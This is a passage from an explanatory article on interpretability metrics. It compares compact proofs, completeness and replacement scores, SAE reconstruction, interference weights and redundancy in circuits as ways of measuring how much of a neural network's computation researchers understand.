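"Cubic" means that the computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points.

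The cubic proof's advantage over running every input grows quickly with the length of the list. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88% accuracy on average.

### The cubic proof, step by step

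1. Multiply the network's weight matrices together to get five tables. They show how much attention the last number pays to each number and to each position, how each attended number and position affects the 64 possible answers, and how the last number affects them directly.
2. Reduce the number of inputs. Take the sequence 7, 50, 23, 12. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 7s and 23s can't mislead the network more than the worse of the two could alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every simplified sequence that keeps the largest and last numbers and uses at most one other, such as 7, 50, 7, 12 or 23, 50, 23, 12, then it is right on the original.
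3. Ignore the order of the numbers by assuming whichever order is worst for the network.
4. Use the tables to check each remaining case, and count an input as correct only if all its simplified versions pass.

There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest, last and third numbers, and at most three possible counts of the third number for each, so the proof needs far fewer than 16.8 million cases. Each case also takes little computation, because the tables already contain most of the results it needs. The guarantee falls short of 99.92% because the network can be right on a sequence even when it fails on one of the simplified versions.

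Gross told Filan that this proof, the first step down from brute force, needs only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism. For instance, because sufficiently small third numbers receive little attention, these proofs treat them all as one case and assume that the worst of them is present.

The averaging trick in the table makes the guarantee less pessimistic. Suppose two parts of the network contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer's lead when the last number is 5, and 0 and 10 when it is 6. The lead is always 10, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives 0. If a proof first subtracts the second part's average for each last number from that part and adds it to the first part, the minimums add up to 10. This trick raises the guarantee from 35% to 70% with a proof of about the same length. Gross and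 colleagues knew where to use it because they knew which parts of the network barely vary, but the trick is algebra and doesn't depend on how the network finds the largest number.

The proofs bound each case separately, so researchers can change the weights of the cases afterwards. They could give more weight to rare inputs, for example, but the guarantee might then be much weaker.

### Unexplained dimensionality

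The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, once you accept the proof's assumptions about its structure. For a part that the proof treats as a black box, you count every number it outputs across all its possible inputs.

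The proof that runs every input treats the whole network as a black box with 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof instead treats the five tables from step 1 as black boxes. Three have $64 \times 64$ entries and two have $64 \times 4$, for a total of 12,800, or about $2^{14}$.

The network has 8,320 weights, so the cubic proof leaves more free numbers than the network has parameters. This is possible because the tables are products of smaller matrices, and unexplained dimensionality treats their entries as if they could vary independently. The measure is therefore not a fraction of the network. Dividing it by the brute-force figure doesn't give a useful fraction either, because the cubic proof would then count as explaining 99.998% of the network.

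Gross and colleagues find that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and describe the correlation as suggestive. In their table, it comes mostly from the large drops between the first three rows. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the one that approximates the attention scores has about half as many unexplained dimensions as the plain one but takes about twice as much computation to check. The correlation also follows partly from the definition of unexplained dimensions, since they are the ones a proof has to check by enumeration, which takes computation.

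There is better evidence that a tighter bound reflects a more accurate explanation. Some of the proofs assume that a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for all of the attention scores. Among the 151 networks, the bound tended to be tighter where this pattern was more dominant, even though the proofs were the same length. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variance in the bound.

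Across strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that using more understanding means compressing the network further, and that this compression is usually lossy.

### Small errors with no pattern

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Subtracting the dominant pattern from each matrix leaves a small remainder that looks random. Multiplying the remainders together would show that their product is small too, but the shortest proofs skip that multiplication to save time, so their bounds must cover the case where the remainders combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues bounded the error this way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

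If 100 errors are each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with random signs, their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 1. If a calculation has three such steps in a row and the proof overestimates by a factor of ten at each, the final bound is 1,000 times too large.

The direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing to the network's performance, but the way a proof handles it can greatly change the accuracy the proof guarantees. One sub-cubic proof that approximates this path guarantees 63% accuracy. A version of about the same length, with a cruder bound on the approximation error, guarantees 0.0003%. The researchers understood the network equally well in both cases.

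A loose bound may show that the researchers don't understand something, or only that worst-case proof is too strict. Gross and colleagues mostly take the first view, and claim that the challenges in writing proofs are really challenges in understanding networks. But they also suspect that there is often no short, intelligible reason why random errors don't accumulate. Similarly, a thousand coin tosses usually give about 500 heads, and no hidden mechanism in the particular sequence explains why.

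For these networks, the second view seems closer to the truth. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. It is correct to call that part noise, but accounting for it still makes the proof longer. The first view is more plausible for another kind of noise that Gross described to Filan, interference from circuits that do something important on other inputs. A researcher can't dismiss those circuits as inactive, and may need to know a good deal about them to show that they are harmless on the inputs being studied.

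One remedy is to relax the standard of proof for the parts that look random. Filan suggested checking a random sample of the entries in a matrix product, and Gross was keen to see someone try it. Surprise accounting similarly accepts estimates instead of proofs. But researchers would have to restrict what they sample. Short proofs are evidence of understanding only because they can't use the much easier method of testing the model on random inputs. If a network answers 1,000 random inputs correctly, you can be 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 99.7%, without knowing anything about how it works.

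### Testing rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. Each network takes two permutations and outputs the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other.

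Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms to explain such networks. Chughtai and colleagues thought the network represented permutations as matrices and multiplied them. Stander and colleagues thought its neurons tracked cosets, which are sets of related permutations, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which accounts for both teams' observations and also describes how the neurons work together.

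Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation and their own into proofs. Each proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in that network. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of permutations alike, so a single run is enough to find its margin.

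On 100 networks, running every input took 2.20 seconds on average. The new explanation's proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The coset explanation's proof guaranteed 0% every time.

The proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, which is why the average was 50.4%. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that the explanation was incorrect for many of those networks, some of which, for instance, lacked combinations of neurons that it requires. Among the 55 networks with no such departure from the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

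Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by changing activations, and the results seemed to fit it. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right and got results in the same direction.

The 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. Many of its observations are true, and the new explanation implies them, but the coset explanation leaves too much unspecified for a worst-case proof to guarantee anything. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous one (a bound that would hold for any network) as only weak evidence against it, partly because they may have translated the coset explanation into a proof more pessimistically than necessary. A true but incomplete explanation can get the same zero as a false one, which is a serious weakness in a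 coverage measure.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add numbers modulo 59. The Clock and Pizza accounts describe what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but researchers had confirmed what happens in between only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and that the layer adds these areas to approximate the area under a curve. The network needs that area to score the possible answers.

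Their proof uses only the weights to bound the error of this approximation for every input. In the main network, the actual error was 3 to 5% of the average size of the area, while the proof could guarantee only that it was below 48 to 70%, depending on which of four curves the neurons were approximating. Any bound below 100% is non-vacuous, but these are far above the actual error because the proof assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and ignores that errors partly cancel between neighbouring rectangles. Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to account for this cancellation.

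The design of these networks should lead them to use the Pizza algorithm, but the Clock formula fits their outputs better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The part of the output that the rectangles explain does follow the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The difference comes from a weaker signal at twice the frequency, which strengthens the right answer on inputs where Pizza barely separates it from the others. Someone who compared only the final outputs would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. Curve fitting and a closer look at the weights settled the question, and the proof only supported the account of the rectangles.

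### A model that writes stories

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a model's causal mechanism, whatever method produced it. In practice, researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, which is like an SAE except that one set of features reconstructs the activations at many layers.

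The proof starts from the features and follows the error through the network. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the bound on the error at layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Here $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_\ell$ bounds the new error the crosscoder makes at that layer. If $K_\ell$ is 3 and $\delta_\ell$ is 0.1 at every layer, with no error at the start, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four.

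The researchers worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It seems to be the largest model anyone has seriously tried to apply compact proofs to. It has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The bound was non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

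Much of the difficulty is that features interact. The proof is short if it can handle features one at a time, but a neuron that receives several at once may respond differently to the combination. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied 30% of the total feature input on average. The researchers raised this to 80% by penalising interactions in training, with only about a 20% rise in reconstruction error. With a milder penalty in a middle layer, the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without a penalty. The researchers have not yet fully worked out the interactions for attention and for the rescaling step between layers.

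A crosscoder can have more parameters than the part of the network it describes, which would be a drawback if the goal were a short description. Gross told Filan that this doesn't matter for a proof, because the aim is to shorten the calculation over all the inputs, and a large dictionary can do that if each input uses only a few features.

### From two scores to one percentage

*guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, a set of slides on the method, gives two ways to reduce the scores to a single number. You can fix the proof's length and look for the tightest bound, or fix the bound and look for the shortest proof.

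With the strategies in the table, a limit of $2^{25}$ operations gives a score of 95%, and a limit of $2^{21}$ gives 70%. A limit of $2^{20}$ is too low for any of them, so the score is 0%. A limit of $2^{47}$ allows a score of 99.92% without any explanation.

If you fix the bound instead, the result is just as sensitive to the value you choose. The average cubic proof is enough for a guarantee of 95%, and it takes 4 million times less compute than running the network on every input. Raising the guarantee to 96% requires also running the network on 0.7% of the inputs, and the combined proof takes only about 145 times less compute.

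A third possibility is to measure how far a proof rises above the straight line of no understanding:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{guaranteed accuracy}}{\text{true accuracy}} - \frac{\text{cost of the proof}}{\text{cost of running every input}}$$

This formula gives zero to a proof that runs every input, to one that runs none, and, if the network is always right, to one that runs half of them. The cubic proof scores 95% and the sub-cubic proof 70%. But the second term is less than a millionth for both, so the amount of computation a proof takes has almost no effect on its score. A proof that took 1,000 times as much computation as the cubic one, with the same guarantee, would also score 95%.

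To take a proof's length into account, you have to choose how many points of guaranteed accuracy you would give up to halve it, and nothing about the network determines that number. The sub-cubic proof is a sixteenth as long as the cubic proof, which is four halvings, and it guarantees 25 points less accuracy, or about 6 points per halving. It is the better proof only if you would give up more than that.

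Comparing proofs by percentage alone, without their length, perversely favors the one that uses less of the mechanism. The cubic proof uses little more than the fact that the network takes its answer from one token. It proves that the network is right on 95% of inputs, but it does so by looking up 12,800 numbers that it doesn't explain.

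## Do the measures agree about the same model?

The five measures define the whole differently, so they can give the same explanation different percentages without contradicting one another. They would still be useful together if they ranked explanations in the same order. Anthropic's replacement models of March 2025 are a good test of whether they do, because Ameisen and colleagues scored them in several ways.

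Their main example is an 18-layer language model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token, to stand in for all of the model's MLPs. Its scores were:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | about 88.5% |
| Completeness score | 80% |
| Replacement score | 61% |
| Same top token as the original model | 50% |

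The variance explained is about 88.5%, assuming that the researchers normalised the reconstruction error of about 11.5% by variance. The completeness and replacement scores describe attribution graphs, and the researchers list them beside an example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The match rate covers only the harder tokens that the original model got right. Nobody seems to have calculated a description length or a compact proof for this model.

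Part of the spread arises because errors accumulate across layers when the replacement model runs by itself, as it does for the match rate. Errors can't accumulate this way when variance explained is measured, because the CLT receives the original model's activations at every layer.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. It left almost twice as large a share unexplained as the CLT for the 18-layer model, despite having three times as many features.

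### Two scores for an attribution graph

The attribution graph has an error node wherever a CLT fails to reproduce an MLP's output. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher can't trace an influence back past one. The completeness and replacement scores both measure how little of the graph depends on error nodes.

To calculate them, researchers ignore whether each connection is positive or negative, and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. Here is an invented graph with one token, two features and one output:

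| Inputs to | From late feature | From early feature | From token | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Late feature | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Early feature | | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The strength of a path is the product of its connection strengths, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The output itself has an influence of 1. The late feature has an influence of 0.6. The early feature has 0.3 directly and $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ through the late feature, for a total of 0.6.

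The completeness score is the share of inputs that don't come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6 + 0.6} = \frac{1.8}{2.2} = 82\%$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the tokens. In this graph, three paths do so. One runs through the early feature alone, one through the late feature alone, and one through both:

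$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.21 = 60\%$$

The other 40% starts at error nodes. A real graph has too many paths to list, so researchers put the rescaled connections in a matrix $A$ and add up paths of every length at once, using $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.

Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more partial credit than the replacement score. Suppose a graph is a single chain of $n$ steps, and errors supply 20% of the input at each step. Completeness is 80% however long the chain is, but the replacement score is $0.8^n$, which is 64% for two steps and 41% for four.

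Neither score covers how the model forms its attention patterns, because they are held fixed in the graph. The model's own neurons get a perfect replacement score, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes, just as they do for variance explained.

Measures with the same name don't always use the same calculation. According to the definitions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features that belong to a group count as explained on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. So a graph's score there depends partly on how many of its features someone has sorted into groups. Pruning a graph also lowers its scores if the removed nodes count as errors.

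### Same order, different gaps

Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the layer they belong to. Both had 10 million features, and for the "telephone" prompt the scores were:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT leads by 2 points on completeness and by 24 on replacement. Path length probably accounts for most of the difference between these leads. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If you treat the "telephone" graphs as simple chains of those lengths, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the reported values. This is only a rough check, because real graphs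 branch and the lengths come from a different prompt.

The 24-point difference doesn't show that the CLT explains that much more of the computation, because the two kinds of transcoder leave nearly the same share to errors at each step, and the CLT takes fewer steps. Whether taking fewer steps is an advantage depends on what the original model does. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features at layer 1. The researchers also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph doesn't show. They acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

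Tests of mechanism can reverse the ranking. When the researchers compared interventions on the replacement and original models, the effects one layer later differed by a normalised squared error of about 0.4 for the CLT. The per-layer transcoders had a smaller error at that layer, although their errors then grew slightly faster. Similarly, larger CLTs did better than smaller ones on reconstruction, match rate and graph scores, but slightly worse on this test.

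You also can't predict one score from another across models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Compared with the 18-layer model, variance explained was lower, at about 70 to 80%, but the replacement score (about 80%) and completeness (about 95%) were much higher. The models differ, and the prompts may also differ in difficulty.

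The measures sometimes agree on which explanation is best. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of deciding which features of a CLT are active, using Qwen3-8B. The paper's method, which shares a fixed number of active features among all the layers, left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the kind of threshold that Ameisen and colleagues used. It also gave higher completeness and replacement scores. But the next-best method, which gives every layer the same number of active features, left 27.6% unexplained on average and did better in the last 9 of the 36 layers, so someone interested in those layers would choose it instead.

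Ameisen and colleagues write that it is "difficult to distill this question to one number". They distinguish how well people understand the features and the graph, whether the graph is sufficient to account for the output, and whether the model uses the mechanisms in the graph. They use the scores to guide improvements and to find prompts on which the method fails, but don't regard them as fundamental quantities to optimise. They choose not to score the simplified diagrams that present most of their findings, which often leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

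### Better reconstruction with the wrong features

Even when several measures agree on a ranking, the ranking could be wrong. This is hard to check in a real language model because nobody knows the true features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 50 known features, each a direction perpendicular to the others. They made each activation by adding together some of these features, 11 on average, and some features tended to occur together.

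An SAE trained to use an average of only 5 features per activation had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same limit had an error of 4.88. When the limit was one or two features, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although the features they learned did not much resemble the true ones.

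A trained SAE can do this by merging features that often occur together. Suppose A and B are perpendicular features with a strength of 1, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Both are active in 80% of activations and only A in the other 20%. An SAE with separate features for A and B has to leave one out whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.8. A single feature that points halfway between A and B reproduces the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when A is active alone. Its average squared error is 0.1, but it represents neither A nor B.

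The researchers also ruled out the possibility that training had failed to find the true features. In a smaller experiment with five features, two of them active on average, they started from the correct SAE and set the limit at 1.8. Training moved it away from the true features. With the limit at 2, the trained SAE learned the true features.

This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, plotting reconstruction quality against the number of active features. A method that always found the true features would look worse than existing methods wherever the limit on active features was too low. Description length would give the same wrong ranking at a fixed limit, because two SAEs of the same size need equally many bits to name their active features, and the one with smaller errors needs fewer bits to correct them. But if the limit can vary, the shortest description might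 well use about 11 features per activation, and at that limit the true features do best.

In the artificial data, true features exist by construction and activations are sums of them, which may not hold for language models. The evidence from real models is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well a few SAE features could predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Performance was best with around 200 active features per token, but many published SAEs have fewer than 100. Their tests didn't include CLTs, but CLT training also rewards small squared errors and few active features, so it probably favors merging features too.

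### How reliable are the benchmarks?

If reconstruction can favour the wrong features, researchers need tests of what the features represent. The standard set of tests for SAEs is SAEBench. In 2026 Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited its metrics in three ways:

1. Score the same SAE several times with different random seeds, to see how much the result changes by chance.
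2. Score artificial SAEs whose true quality is known, to see whether better ones get higher scores.
3. Score SAEs at different points in their training, to see whether the metric can tell them apart.

Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. One is Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether deleting the features for one concept affects detection of only that concept. The other is Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a person's profession.

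The remaining metrics were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. The most reliable was a version of the test that predicts labels from a few features, the same kind of test that pointed to 200 active features. Even this metric was poor at separating variants of the same SAE design.

Some apparent disagreements between measures may therefore be noise. If scoring one SAE twice can change its result by three points, a two-point difference between two SAEs is no reason to prefer either. Completeness and replacement scores don't depend on a random seed once the graph is fixed, but they vary between prompts. The CLT's completeness lead of 0.80 to 0.78 could easily disappear on another prompt. However, Ameisen and colleagues averaged the graph scores over 260 prompts and found that switching to CLTs brought a bigger improvement than any other change they made.

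### Completeness as one dimension of five

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every explanation on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, new settings or a paraphrased prompt? |
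| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors? |

"Completeness" here includes loss recovered and unexplained variance as well as a graph's completeness score. An explanation can do well on one dimension and badly on another. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, for example, the influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. This is evidence of attribution faithfulness, but the correlation could be the same whether error nodes supplied a tenth of the influence or most of it.

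The metrics within a dimension can also differ. One of the survey's metrics for completeness is behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which ablating the identified parts changes the result by at least a chosen threshold. Suppose the ablation changes the gap between two answers' logits by 2 on 20% of the prompts, by 0.3 on 60%, and not at all on the rest. Coverage is 80% if the threshold is 0.1 and 20% if it is 1.

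The measures also differ in what level of performance they score as zero. The survey's sufficiency score, which belongs to causal validity, divides the performance of the identified parts alone by the performance of the full model. If the full model answers every question in a yes-or-no set correctly and a circuit answers 75% correctly, the circuit's sufficiency is 75%. But guessing would get half the answers right, and subtracting that 50% from both figures before dividing, as loss recovered does with its baseline, gives the same circuit a score of 50%.

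Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are "not uniquely correct" and that the thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. They recommend that researchers report all five dimensions, along with the cases where the explanation fails. They give no formula for combining the five into a single score.

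## Does a network's computation divide into parts that add up to a whole?

People who ask what percentage of a model's computation researchers understand often imagine that each explained part accounts for a share of the whole and that the shares add up. This requires a unit for measuring the parts, and parts that contribute separately.

### Four sizes for the same part

An invented network scores ten-word film reviews, giving better reviews higher scores. It has two parts that each add to the score. The first is a table with one weight for each of 1,000 words. The network looks up the review's ten words and adds their weights. The second part feeds 24 numbers about punctuation and sentence length into 10 neurons and adds their weighted outputs. It has $24 \times 10 + 10 = 250$ weights, each requiring one multiplication and one addition. On an average review, the table moves the score by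 3 points and the neurons by 2.

Suppose researchers understand the table completely and the neurons not at all. If the table's total counts as one feature and each neuron as another, the explained share is:

| Whole | Table | Neurons | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| Arithmetic operations | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Features | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Influence on the score | 3 points | 2 points | 60% |

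The first two rows differ so much because a lookup table stores many weights but uses only a few at a time. The figures also change with the counting method and the inputs. Counting each word's entry as a separate feature would give 99% instead of 9%. For 100-word reviews, the table would take 100 additions, and its share of the operations would rise to 17%. The influence figure, the closest of the four to a graph's completeness score, depends on which reviews the researchers use. A fifth possible measure, bits, depends on the choice of encoding.

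### Connections that nobody needs

All four rows count everything the network does, but some of its connections may be useless. Language models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If three features share the plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, activating the first at strength 1 also gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the others. A later part of the network that reads the second feature receives that −0.5 even if the first feature is irrelevant to that part's function.

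*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It describes the transformer's MLP with a transcoder and multiplies the weight matrices together to find how strongly each unit directly affects every other, such as each token's effect on each feature and each feature's effect on each possible next token. The paper calls these strengths virtual weights, and there are 331 million of them, over 100 times the number of parameters. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

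In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But on the direct path, which bypasses attention and the MLP, the largest virtual weight from "IN" connects it to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far the next-token probabilities would move if a weight were set to zero. Helpfulness is how much the loss would rise after the same change, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text.

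Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Judged by the effect on loss, most of the 331 million weights don't belong in the whole. But 47.6% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, which extrapolates to about 158 million in the full set. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights supply 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% supply 99%.

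Suppose researchers managed to explain the 10 million most helpful virtual weights, and that all of these would survive the 70% cut. Their share would be:

| Whole | Size | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All virtual weights | 331 million | 3% |
| Weights with positive helpfulness | 158 million | 6% |
| Weights left after removing the least effective 70% | 99 million | 10% |
| Total positive helpfulness | | over 90% |

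The seemingly strong result in the last row would have required the researchers to explain more than three times as many connections as the model has parameters.

The argument for leaving interference out of the whole is that a connection like the one to "utions" is a side effect of limited space, and training never rewarded it. The argument for keeping it in is that it is part of what the model computes, as is GPT-2's preference for even numbers. In practice it would be hard to say which weights to exclude, because there is no gap in effectiveness between the weights that matter and those that don't. A weight also typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so one that counts as interference on this mix of English and computer code might be useful on another.

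Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would leave a small set of weights to explain. They suspect the choice of units is the problem, because the same model can need many connections between one set of units and few between another set.

### How much of the graph does a prediction need?

Researchers can also define the whole separately for each prediction, as whatever the network needed to make that prediction. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated this for 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia.

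They treat the model as a graph with an edge for everything that goes into an activation, including each MLP's output and what each attention head brings from each earlier token. To find a subgraph, they start at the final activation and work backwards, keeping an edge if the vector it carries is larger than a threshold and setting it to zero otherwise. They use fifteen thresholds to get subgraphs of different sizes.

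They then compare each subgraph's next-token probabilities with the full model's. Their measure of error, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the two explanations of "The cat slept on the" in the section on behavioural agreement, it would be 0.30 and 0.06. Density is the area under the curve of error against subgraph size:

$$\rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\, ds$$

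Here $s$ is the share of edges kept and $\epsilon(s)$ is the error. If the error fell linearly from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density would be 0.5. If it fell linearly to 0 with 10% of the edges, the density would be 0.05.

In all 13 models the error fell roughly in a straight line, and the densities clustered around the middle of the scale. In OLMo2-7B, subgraphs with about 30% of the edges were typically enough to recover the most likely next token, but recovering the rest of the probabilities took many more edges. Density also varied between inputs. In the same model, one passage had a density of 0.5 and another 0.8. Passages that were dense in one model tended to be dense in others (average correlation 0.48), and rarer words tended to need denser computation.

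If the whole is the computation needed for a particular prediction, its size varies from one prediction to another. A circuit with 10% of the network's edges could be most of the computation needed for one passage but a small part of that needed for another.

The densities are probably too high, because Kervadec and colleagues choose edges by the size of what each edge carries, and a large component of an activation can have little effect on the output. They acknowledge that a better method might find smaller subgraphs, and that setting edges to zero may do more damage than a gentler ablation. They add that high density might reflect redundancy, with several pathways able to do the same job.

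### Shares that sum to 0% or 200%

Redundancy creates a problem that no choice of unit can solve. Suppose two pathways, A and B, can each produce the right answer alone. If you remove only A, the answer is still right, so A seems to contribute nothing. If you remove only B, the answer is also still right, so A seems to contribute everything, and the same reasoning applies to B.

Now suppose the network needs both pathways, as when one finds the relevant word and the other copies it to the output. Removing either one destroys performance, and neither achieves anything alone. The results are then reversed:

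| | Loss when you remove one | Sum | Score when you keep only one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pathway is enough | 0% each | 0% | 100% each | 200% |
| The network needs both | 100% each | 200% | 0% each | 0% |
| Each pathway supplies half | 50% each | 100% | 50% each | 100% |

Only in the last row do the two methods agree and the shares sum to 100%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, called these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates and looked for them in GPT-2 small. They corrupted one connection at a time in a normal run, which finds important connections in AND and ADDER gates. They also restored one connection at a time in a corrupted run, which finds those in OR and ADDER gates. Comparing the two sets shows which kind of gate each connection belongs to.

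As a check, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component during the IOI task. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two did much more. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this partly follows from their method, which classified a connection as OR because the first search missed it. Most OR gates joined connections with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined connections with different functions.

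ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so adding up shares might be a fair approximation for much of this task. But nobody knows what proportion of the network is additive in this sense. With one search method, the three kinds of connection were nearly equal in number, while with another, ADDER connections far outnumbered each of the other two kinds.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-known backups are also in the IOI circuit. Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads took over part of the job, and heads that normally make the right name less likely did so less strongly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers. Ablating one attention layer made another compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during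 training, so it might be expected to encourage backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that such backups don't switch on in response to damage. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements and measured the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the gap. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, giving a single neuron the value it had on the opposite statement cut the gap from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 53%. (That reverses the neuron's signal. If the effect is roughly linear, merely removing the signal would have cost only about 26%, so this share also depends on the choice of zero.)

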